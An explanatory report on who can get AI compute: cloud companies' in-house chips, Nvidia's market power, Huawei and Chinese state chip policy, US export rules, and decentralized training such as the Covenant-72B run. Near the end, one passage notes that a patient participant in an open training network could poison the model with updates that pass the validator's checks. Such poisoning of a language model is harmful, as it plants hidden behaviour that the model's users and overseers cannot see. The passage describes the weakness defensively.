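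### Do TPUs free GPUs for other customers?

Work that runs on a TPU or Trainium chip doesn't need a GPU. If all of Anthropic's million TPUs are seventh-generation chips, they provide as much compute as about 2.3 million H100s, equal to 40% of all the compute outside the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had tried to rent that many GPUs instead, far fewer would have been left for other customers.

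But when HBM is scarce, the memory in a TPU could have gone into a GPU. An Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM, about the same as Nvidia's B200. When Ibarra and colleagues tested both chips with many simultaneous users, each Ironwood chip processed 9,364 tokens a second and each B200 processed 8,903. The memory in Anthropic's TPUs could therefore have gone into about as many B200s, with about the same total output. TPUs free GPUs for other customers mainly when something other than memory or packaging limits production.

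The memory shortage is a weak argument against in-house chips, because if Google had no TPUs, it would buy more GPUs and use about as much high-bandwidth memory.

Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 21% in both years. These figures don't show in-house chips crowding out Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out chips designed by Meta and Microsoft, so the in-house total was somewhat higher, but Nvidia's growth clearly had the larger effect.

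The balance may have shifted in 2026. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs with about half the computing power of all the TPUs that Epoch AI estimates Google owned at the end of 2025. TechSpot reports that Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's chips, expects the main difficulty with the next Trainium to be getting enough production from TSMC.

### What happens to old chips

In-house chips reduce the supply of used hardware. Google's TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If Google had bought GPUs instead, it could have sold them to a reseller when it replaced them, and a university could have bought a few. An old TPU is hard to use outside a Google data centre because it depends on Google's racks, chip-to-chip network and compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip.

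This made little difference in 2026, when customers were renewing contracts even for three-year-old H100s and few owners wanted to sell. It would matter more in a glut. Used GPUs would then become cheap for everyone, while Google and Amazon would still decide who could use their old chips and at what price.

### Has competition lowered Nvidia's prices?

In November 2025, SemiAnalysis argued that customers gain from TPUs "even before turning one on", because the option of switching helps them get a better price from Nvidia. SiliconANGLE made the same point about Meta, which was negotiating with several chipmakers at once. But this works only for customers that can carry out a threat to switch, such as Meta, which can order a million TPUs. A university group has nowhere to buy a TPU server, so it can't use TPUs to bargain with Nvidia.

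Nvidia rental prices rose for small customers during most of 2026, even as Google shipped far more TPUs. Based on the available figures, prices might have risen further without the TPUs, but competition was too weak to offset higher demand and more expensive memory.

Nvidia also charges much more than its new competitors plan to. SemiAnalysis estimates the price of a Trainium3 chip at $20,000–25,000, against about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200, according to TechSpot. Morgan Stanley expects Google to keep 30% of the price of the TPUs it sells after production costs, while Nvidia keeps more than 70%. If Google and Amazon sold to anyone who asked, Nvidia would probably have to lower its prices more widely. As long as they sell to only a few large customers, Nvidia can offer those customers discounts and leave its other prices unchanged.

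A lower price helps only if the chip does the same work. Ibarra and colleagues tested an open-weight model, Qwen3.5 397B, at 100 tokens a second for each user. A million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, 19% less than on Nvidia's B200 ($0.222) and 34% less than on Nvidia's B300 ($0.276). Ironwood's advantage was larger when speed for each user mattered less.

These results show what a TPU can do under good conditions. Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for this model, and the costs are for a large laboratory that buys its own chips. Nvidia was still ahead with models compressed to four bits per parameter, which Ironwood can't process directly. Its linked 72-GPU systems also had an advantage of about 30% at medium response times. Cloud companies don't have to pass lower costs on to customers, and they have little reason to do so during a shortage.

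### Moving a model to another chip

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free software framework that Meta created. PyTorch does its heavy arithmetic with small programs called kernels, which engineers write for a particular type of chip. On Nvidia GPUs, kernels use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Developers have spent nearly two decades building on CUDA, so a new model usually runs on Nvidia chips first.

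TPUs used to require JAX, Google's framework, or software that translated PyTorch into JAX. In 2026, Google introduced TorchTPU, which connects PyTorch to TPUs more directly. The goal, according to Google's *TorchTPU*, is for developers to name the TPU as the device and leave the model's core code unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that by October, Meta was serving models in production with a version of SGLang built on TorchTPU, and Google had announced an open-source version of vLLM, a similar program. Amazon offers a comparable tool, TorchNeuron, for Trainium.

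A model that runs on a new chip may still run badly. Ironwood multiplies numbers in a grid of 256 by 256 cells. If a matrix in the model is narrower than that, the compiler fills the remaining cells with zeros, so the useful share of the grid is at most:

useful share = width of the matrix ÷ 256

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a width of 64 in attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. At most a quarter of a TPU's computing grid does useful work in that step, unless engineers write new kernels that pack the numbers more tightly. Nvidia's GPUs work in smaller blocks and lose almost no efficiency at this width. Ibarra and colleagues conclude that some models take weeks to move to TPUs, while others need new kernels before they can match a GPU.

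Trainium raises similar problems. Reactor, a start-up that builds AI infrastructure, began moving one model to Trainium in March 2026. The move took a couple of months, with help from AI agents and several Amazon employees, according to TechSpot. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia chips.

Large customers can justify this effort much more easily. If moving a model takes $500,000 of engineers' time, a start-up that spends $28.6 million a year on 1,000 rented H100s recovers the cost within a year if the new chips cut its bill by 2%. A university group that rents eight H200s for 2,000 hours a year spends about $74,000, so it wouldn't recover the cost within six years even if the new chips were free.

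The group can avoid most of this work by choosing a model that someone else has already ported. By July 2026, SGLang ran several major model families on TPUs, including Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, according to LMSYS (2026). Large companies pay for much of this software because they own more than one type of chip. *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), written by engineers from Meta and Google, describes fleets with several types of chip as the new standard. Small operators can use the open-source results for free.

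Software lock-in is therefore weakening, but its effect on independence still depends on the chip. An operator whose code is written for CUDA is tied to Nvidia's chips but can rent them from dozens of companies or keep them in its own building. Code tuned for TPUs ties most operators to Google Cloud, so Google, which controls the chip design, can also end their access.

### Nvidia's own integration

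Nvidia also operates at several steps of the supply chain. Besides chips and CUDA, it sells the networks that connect its GPUs, and it invests in cloud companies that buy from it. Its share of AI chips is large enough for foreclosure, but it has little reason to refuse a start-up, because it makes most of its money selling chips and gains when almost any AI company succeeds with them. Google, by contrast, earns money from Gemini, so a successful competitor can take sales from it.

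Nvidia has a motive to keep other chip designers away from customers, a practice economists call customer foreclosure. Its fast NVLink connections help it do this, since a neocloud can't simply add TPUs or AMD chips to the same linked system. Neoclouds' dependence on Nvidia for chips and money may also help.

In spring 2026, executives from three neoclouds, Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, said they had no plans to adopt Google's TPUs soon, according to The Information's *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs*. Nvidia is the main supplier to all three, an important investor in them and in some cases a major customer. Google had discussed placing TPUs with CoreWeave and another neocloud, Crusoe, but the talks mostly came to nothing.

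The executives gave a simpler explanation, which is that customers want Nvidia chips. Nebius said that 99% of the demand it sees is for Nvidia GPUs. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins argued that even if this fell to 90%, a company would still invest in the 90%. Neoclouds borrow heavily and need to keep their chips rented, so low demand for TPUs is a good reason to avoid them, with or without pressure from Nvidia.

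The two explanations are hard to separate, because Nvidia's investments help neoclouds offer more Nvidia chips, which gives developers more reason to write for CUDA. Google's experience suggests that a competitor has to spend heavily to break in. Google found a partner in Fluidstack, a smaller company that delivers TPUs to Anthropic, only after guaranteeing billions of dollars of the leases and debt involved. Nvidia has also made agreements with promising AI companies, including Anthropic, to maintain close ties with them, according to heise online's *Nvidia competition*.

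Nvidia's integration mostly limits which chips an independent operator can choose, while a cloud company's integration limits the operator's choice of who controls the chip.

### What the three operators gain or lose

The start-up has the most to gain. It can ask Google and Amazon for prices, compare them with those of neoclouds, and use a cheaper chip if that chip runs its model well. It could also keep its model in ordinary PyTorch and test it regularly on Nvidia hardware, so it can leave if its supplier raises prices or becomes a competitor. But until the Blackstone company opens or Google accepts smaller buyers, TPUs can at best give the start-up cheaper compute, and it would still depend on a hyperscaler to use them.

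The university group gains a little from these chips if it rents compute and almost nothing if it wants to own hardware. It can serve a supported open-weight model on TPUs when Google Cloud has them available, but neither Google nor Amazon sells it anything comparable to a single eight-GPU server. Over several years, it may also find fewer cheap used GPUs for sale than if hyperscalers had bought only GPUs.

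Chips designed by cloud companies barely affect the volunteer. Google and Amazon don't sell TPUs or Trainium as cards for home computers, and a sixth-generation TPU rented from Google Cloud has 32 gigabytes of memory, the same as an RTX 5090. CUDA runs on both consumer cards and data-centre GPUs, so the volunteer can later move a program that works at home to a rented H100 with few changes.

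## Do state-backed chip industries narrow or widen access?

States sometimes create a "national champion" by giving a company money, orders or protection so that it will lead a strategic industry. The clearest example in AI chips is China's Huawei, whose Ascend chips give Chinese operators an alternative to Nvidia that needs no American export licence. But Huawei makes too few of them, and the buyers named in news reports are mostly large companies. Outside China, American export rules currently affect small operators more than any national champion does.

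### How states influence who gets chips

| Means | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | More than $100 billion of Chinese support for chipmaking | Adds supply, usually after several years |
| Equity | The US government's stake of about 10% in Intel | Adds supply if the company invests the money, and can attach conditions |
| Purchase orders | South Korea's plan to buy up to 50,000 Nvidia GPUs | Redirects supply at first, but large orders can encourage new production |
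| Import discouragement | China's order that state-backed data centres use domestic chips | Redirects demand to domestic companies and gives up foreign supply |
| Export licences | American licences for Nvidia chips sent to Malaysia | Redirect supply and attach conditions |
| Direct allocation | Chinese officials giving Huawei priority at a chip factory | Redirects supply |

China set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. Self-sufficiency in chips became a national security priority after the United States restricted exports to the Chinese companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. CSIS puts the government's financial support at more than $100 billion.

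China's government also puts pressure on manufacturers. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, and several companies linked to Huawei are expanding advanced production with state backing, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Hua Hong, the second-largest, used to make mostly older types of chip, but joined the effort when central and local governments demanded more domestic production, KrASIA reports.

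New factories take years to build, but a government can restrict imports immediately. Beijing reportedly ordered all state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch*. SMIC couldn't meet the demand. By November 2025, officials were trying to give Huawei priority by intervening in how SMIC distributed its output, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Magzter.

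This kind of allocation doesn't increase the supply of chips. If SMIC uses a wafer for Huawei, a smaller Chinese designer such as Cambricon can't have it. The Tom's Hardware article *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* reports that the effects are most visible in public clouds and state-funded data centres, where a Chinese university group or start-up would probably look to rent chips.

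### Why Huawei can't make more chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. In computing power, the 2026 chips equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. The kind of memory Huawei can get largely determines which chips it makes:

| Chip | Expected number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
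| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips use foreign HBM, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the companies to use up this stock in 2026.

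China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is trying to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis expects it to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. That would still leave Huawei far behind, because Nvidia also gets more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory. Epoch separates the two causes:

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

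If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its total gap with Nvidia would be nearly 200 times in 2026 (about 73 for memory × 2.7 for chip performance) and about 100 times in 2028 (about 11 × 9). The memory gap would shrink to less than a sixth of its 2026 size, but the total gap would only halve because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's.

SMIC makes most of Huawei's newest processors, and its technology limits how good they can be. American export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC. Huawei could use larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the share of dies that work is:

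working share = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei's main 2025 chip, the 910C, had two dies of about the larger size, many reportedly made by TSMC. The 950 has two dies of about the smaller size, probably because Huawei wanted SMIC to waste less silicon.

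The forecasts also depend on how China divides its memory among chip designers. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, with the rest going to designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba. If officials gave Huawei all of it in 2026, Huawei could make about 30% more chips with Chinese HBM, but its domestic competitors would have almost none. Chinese buyers would then have access to more Ascend chips but have fewer sellers to choose from.

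If the United States let Nvidia export three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China's access to chips therefore still depends more on US export licences than on its own subsidies.

### Who gets Ascend chips?

Huawei was Tencent's largest domestic chip supplier in 2026, and a source expects it to remain so in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). ByteDance also buys from Huawei. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba are moving money from Nvidia to domestic chips because new American rules threaten their access to computing power abroad.

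Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of that budget to other chipmakers. Half of 30 billion yuan would buy roughly 110,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, or 7% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Tencent will probably spend some of the money with Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in, but a shift by one company this large can still make other buyers wait longer.

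Huawei also keeps many chips for its own data centres. Its site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye (2026) made this estimate for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They worked out how much power the buildings could use from the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images, and assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

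The estimate for Horinger was about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the site could have about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye think Horinger serves many kinds of users, but satellite images can't show who they are or what they pay.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, already serves many of its users on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model handles substantial traffic on Ascend 950 chips and generates about 138 tokens a second in each stream. This shows that the chips work in a large commercial service, but not that DeepSeek has enough of them. In October, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reported that the company "cannot buy the compute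 it needs".

A small operator shouldn't expect the same efficiency. On average, DeepSeek's requests contained about 98,000 tokens of input, but 97.2% of it matched text that the system had already processed and stored, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). Each chip processed 26,030 new input tokens a second, which allowed it to handle:

26,030 ÷ (1 − 0.972) ≈ 930,000 input tokens a second

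If half of a university group's input were repeated, the same chip would handle only about 52,000.

None of these accounts shows how long a Chinese university would wait for eight Ascend chips, or whether it would have to accept conditions on their use. The press covers only large orders. The reports on official allocation also rely on unnamed sources, who describe priorities without giving quantities.

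Chinese policy plausibly favours large operators over small ones, but the evidence is thin, partly because even China's total capacity is hard to establish. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count is more than 24 gigawatts across over 1,000 sites, and it found that the largest Chinese cloud company leases a fifth of the national total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government also can't know how China uses its compute unless sellers have to identify their customers.

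### Ascend chips outside China

Foreign customers have been able to rent Ascend 950 clusters from Huawei's cloud since 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Earlier that month, Huawei and several other Chinese companies opened a cluster of 950DTs in a southern Chinese port city for foreign customers, at a cost of about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). In June, Huawei said it was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

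IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) attributes foreign demand for Huawei's AI clusters to geopolitics and to customers who want more than one supplier. Renting from Huawei gives a start-up another supplier, but not independent compute. Huawei develops its own Pangu AI models, so it is a potential competitor. If the chips are in China, the start-up's data also comes under Chinese law.

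The 950DT could suit the university group quite well if Huawei sold the group a server. Eight 144-gigabyte chips would have 1,152 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than eight H200s, and could read it at 83% of their speed. Huawei also lists a 96-gigabyte version, which Epoch AI expects to make up the 2026 supply. Eight of those would still hold the 600-gigabyte Kimi K2.5.

The 950DT does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, but a group with a few users leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle anyway. At Epoch's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, both chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

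Software is a larger obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, but Shan and Patel, who tested the 950PR, consider Huawei's software already mature.

The two judgements may partly reflect different tasks. DeepSeek's current service shows that Ascend chips can run a finished model well after skilled engineers have adapted it. Running a model is much less demanding than training a new one. DeepSeek has published the code it uses under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. A university group could use that code to run a DeepSeek model, but Nvidia chips would still be a much safer choice if the group wanted to train an unusual model of its own.

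### Do Chinese open-weight models make up for scarce chips?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which activates 32 billion parameters per token, on about 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed assumed for an H100, the university group's eight chips would need roughly 30 years to do this. The start-up's 1,000 chips would need about 12 weeks and cost around $8 million to rent, not counting failed experiments and later training stages.

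Everlyn and colleagues name Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 as the latest in a series of strong Chinese open-weight models. A government can stop future releases but can't delete copies people have already downloaded. The volunteer also benefits, but only from models small enough to run on a graphics card.

An open-weight model still needs chips to run on. In late 2026, those chips were expensive partly because so many people wanted to run open-weight models. These models therefore make up for a shortage of training compute much better than for a shortage of serving compute. They also help the start-up less if its business depends on a model that competitors can't download.

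The supply of new models also depends on chips. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, until the United States tightened its rules in November 2026. AsiaOne reports that Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, has since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, and that Moonshot warned the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. The export rule would then also delay upgrades for users outside China, such as a university group in Toronto that runs Moonshot's models but has never bought or rented a Chinese chip.

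Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips have begun to serve popular models and are starting to train them. The chips could eventually make these models less dependent on American policy. But until Huawei can produce many more, Chinese developers have to divide a limited supply between training new models and serving existing ones.

### American export rules

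In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued worldwide export controls known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule would have left the United States and 18 close allies almost unrestricted, limited most other countries, and kept the existing bans on China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

The diffusion rule let approved large cloud companies from the United States or allied countries build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. In return, each company had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

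Under an exception for small orders, a buyer in most countries could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips didn't count towards the country's limit. Both the university group and the start-up would have qualified.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement rule requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction. The law firm says the new rule also removes several of the diffusion rule's licence exceptions, apparently including the one for small orders.

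| Buyer | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Rule since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian university that wants eight H100s | No licence | Licence |
| Brazilian start-up that wants 1,000 H100s | No licence | Licence |
| American cloud company building in Brazil | General approval, with limits on each country's share | No licence, but the exporter must report it |

A small Brazilian operator is worse off than it would have been under the diffusion rule, which had a reputation for being stricter. It could avoid needing an export licence by renting from an American cloud company in Brazil, but it would need that company's approval. The US government says it requires the licences because buyers might pass chips on to China. A university with one server adds little to that risk, but it may find the paperwork harder than a large company would.

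The November rule also covers rented compute. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs licensed chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another arms-embargoed country.

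The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. About 220 B300s reach it if the calculation uses their peak four-bit speed.

A Chinese-owned start-up that wanted 1,000 H100s would exceed the threshold by itself. One that wanted eight would be far below it, but the threshold appears to apply to all Chinese-owned customers together, across a data centre and any others linked to it. A neocloud near the limit might therefore refuse even a very small customer. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

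These conditions still apply after the sale. If a neocloud buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the change can require a licence, even if the neocloud bought the chips second-hand. The owner can still run its own work, but it has less freedom to choose its customers.

American rules have also made Chinese chip designers more dependent on their own government. AsiaOne reports that TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the November rule closed one way of proving compliance, and that it generally steered them towards much older manufacturing processes. Designers who lose access to TSMC have to compete for capacity at SMIC, where Chinese officials have already intervened in favour of Huawei.

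### Intel, South Korea and the Gulf states

The American government also supports companies at home. In August 2025, it agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants and other awards Intel had won but not yet received, so the stake added little new funding. The government also got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories.

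Intel could become an alternative to TSMC for American chip designers, which would make the supply of AI chips less dependent on Taiwan. But the deal doesn't reserve any chips for small operators, so they would benefit only if Intel's factories eventually increased the supply of AI chips or lowered their price.

South Korea has two of the three leading HBM makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, but still buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs. Up to 50,000 would go to the government and the rest to Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver, an internet company that develops its own AI models. These four large companies would therefore get about four-fifths of the chips. A Korean start-up would benefit mainly if the government gave it access to the public share or if one of the companies rented chips out.

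In the Gulf, American licences and local champions reinforce each other. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, with security and reporting requirements. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, either company's full allowance would provide slightly more computing power than Cottier and Bye estimate for Horinger. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and develops its own models. A start-up in Riyadh that rents from Humain has local compute but depends on a competitor and on the Saudi and US governments.

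Many other countries are planning national AI capacity. According to Frost and colleagues, this adds resilience but means paying the same fixed costs several times. They suggest that smaller economies may do better to specialise, for example in applications or in adapting existing models.

### Dependence on a company or on a government

A state-backed chipmaker can protect a country's operators from a foreign government's restrictions. When the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, Tencent and ByteDance could move part of their Nvidia budgets to Huawei. Without Chinese chipmakers, they could only have scaled back their plans.

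That protection is still incomplete. Without foreign HBM, Huawei would lose about a third of its estimated 2026 output, and three-quarters of the rest would be 950PRs, whose slower memory makes them better at processing input than at generating text. Akimitsu argues that countries can reduce such dependence over time, because many of the most concentrated steps in the supply chain result from past investment rather than geology. But CXMT's expansion shows that this takes a long time, even with strong state support.

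Huawei has hardly changed the choice available to the rest of the world. If Nvidia and Huawei were the only suppliers, Nvidia would supply about 96% of the computing power in 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, would be about 9,290, which corresponds to 1.08 equal-sized companies.

The case against state-backed chipmakers is that operators would depend on a powerful government instead of a powerful company. Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state that controls a central point in an economic network can cut others off and collect information about them. The US government can already do both through the licences and reporting requirements in its export rules. China could gain similar power through its control over SMIC and over data centres that serve foreign customers.

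Governments can also be harder to bargain with than companies. Nvidia usually has a reason to sell, but a government loses almost nothing directly by refusing a licence, and it may consider the refusal worthwhile even if its own companies lose billions in sales. A small operator can't change that decision by offering a higher price.

On the current evidence, state-backed chipmakers have widened access mainly for large companies in their own countries. Small operators could still gain from two rival suppliers, especially if they can move their work from one supplier's chips to the other's. DeepSeek's published code runs on both Ascend and Nvidia Blackwell chips, which makes switching easier for anyone who uses its models.

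Switching to Huawei's chips may still carry political risk. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips without its permission could violate American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A start-up in São Paulo that rented Ascend chips while waiting for a licence to import Nvidia's might therefore make that licence harder to get.

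## Can networks open to anyone train large models?

In March 2026, a network open to anyone with suitable hardware finished training Covenant-72B. It scores close to models that companies and research groups trained in ordinary data centres in 2023 and 2024. But each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Other networks have required only one graphics card, but they either trained a much smaller model or stopped after two days.

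### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the usual method, called data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and train on different text. After every step, the groups exchange and average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. Each group then makes the same adjustment to its copy. No group can start the next step until the exchange is over.

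The gradients of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 288 gigabytes at four bytes each. Uploading them at 110 megabits a second, a fairly good home connection, would take almost six hours. In the Covenant run, each step took about 40 seconds of computing, so chips that exchanged gradients in the usual way would have been idle more than 99% of the time. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, a 2025 Epoch AI article, calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 this way at 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years.

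Data centres avoid the problem with much faster connections. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers exchange tens, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026).

Ordinary training also stalls when a machine drops out, because one missing chip holds up all the others. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy because it controlled all the hardware. In a network open to anyone, someone may leave every few minutes and never come back.

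### DiLoCo: exchanging less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each peer train alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. Each round has four stages:

1. All peers start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Peer *i* takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own text and ends up with slightly different parameters, θᵢ.
3. The peer calculates how far it has moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
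4. The peers average these differences, and everyone updates the shared model: new θ = θ − α × average of Δᵢ.

The number α controls how far the shared model moves. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two peers finish their steps with 0.90 and 0.94. These differ from the starting value by 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If α is 1, the new shared value is 0.92.

With 500 steps per round, the peers exchange data a 500th as often, and Epoch AI reports that this reduces the quality of the model only slightly. Adding peers reduces it more, because each copy drifts in its own direction between exchanges. Going from one peer to eight has about the same effect as training with a third less compute. Epoch's simple extrapolation suggests that a network of 10,000 peers would need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model. By the same extrapolation, 20 peers,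 the most that could contribute to one round of the Covenant run, would need about 1.8 times as much.

### SparseLoCo: sending less each time

Even with DiLoCo, each peer in the Covenant run would have had to send 288 gigabytes per round. Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo, which adds three kinds of compression. A peer sends only its largest changes, rounds them heavily, and remembers what it left out:

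Cᵢ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵢ + Δᵢ))

new eᵢ = β × eᵢ + Δᵢ − Cᵢ

new θ = θ − α × average of Cᵢ

Cᵢ is the compressed update the peer sends. Top-k keeps the *k* largest values in each block and drops the rest, and Q rounds the values that remain. The error memory, eᵢ, stores what the peer has not yet sent, and β, which was set to 0.95, gradually shrinks older unsent values.

The error memory keeps small but steady changes from being lost. Suppose a parameter needs to move by 0.01 every round, but the peer sends only changes above 0.03. The stored change grows from 0.010 to 0.020 to 0.029, then reaches 0.037 in the fourth round, when the peer sends it.

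The Covenant peers divided most of the model into blocks of 4,096 parameters and sent 64 values from each. A value took 2 bits, enough for four levels. Its position in the block took another 12, because 2¹² is 4,096. The average cost per parameter was therefore:

64 × (12 + 2) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits

Compression shrank a full update for 72 billion parameters by a factor of about 146, from 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per value to about 2 gigabytes. The peers also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than they would have with ordinary training.

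A more compact encoding could have stored each position in about 7.4 bits instead of 12 and reduced the update to 1.3 gigabytes, but Lidin and colleagues found that the smaller size didn't justify the extra processing.

They report that the peers computed for 20 minutes per round and then spent 70 seconds on average exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. But 70 seconds doesn't fit the connection speeds they give, which are at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, a peer would need nearly two and a half minutes to upload its own update and about ten to download updates from 19 others. The chips would then be busy only about 60% of the time.

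The reported 70 seconds fits much better if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger than megabits. In that case, the peers needed download speeds of about 4 gigabits a second, which are common in data centres but rare in homes. The run still shows that training can work without a data centre's internal network, but not that it would work well over a typical home connection.

### Accepting work from strangers

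Some participants in an open network may send useless or harmful updates. Gauntlet, the validator in the Covenant run, tests whether updates improve the model's predictions. A single test is unreliable, so Gauntlet also keeps a long-term ranking of peers, using a rating system designed for multiplayer games. It runs quicker checks on every peer to confirm that the peer is still active and has the current version of the model. It also rescales each update relative to the median update size so that no peer can dominate the average with one huge change.

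At least 70 peers contributed at some point. Each peer is a registration on the Bittensor blockchain, and one owner could have held several, so the number of separate people or companies is unknown. On average, 24.4 peers were active in a round and the model used updates from 16.9 of them. The work of the others, roughly three in ten active peers, went unused because they failed a check or were spares.

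These checks are good at catching lazy participants but weaker against a patient attacker, whose update can improve predictions on ordinary text while also teaching the model something harmful that the test doesn't cover.

### How good is Covenant-72B?

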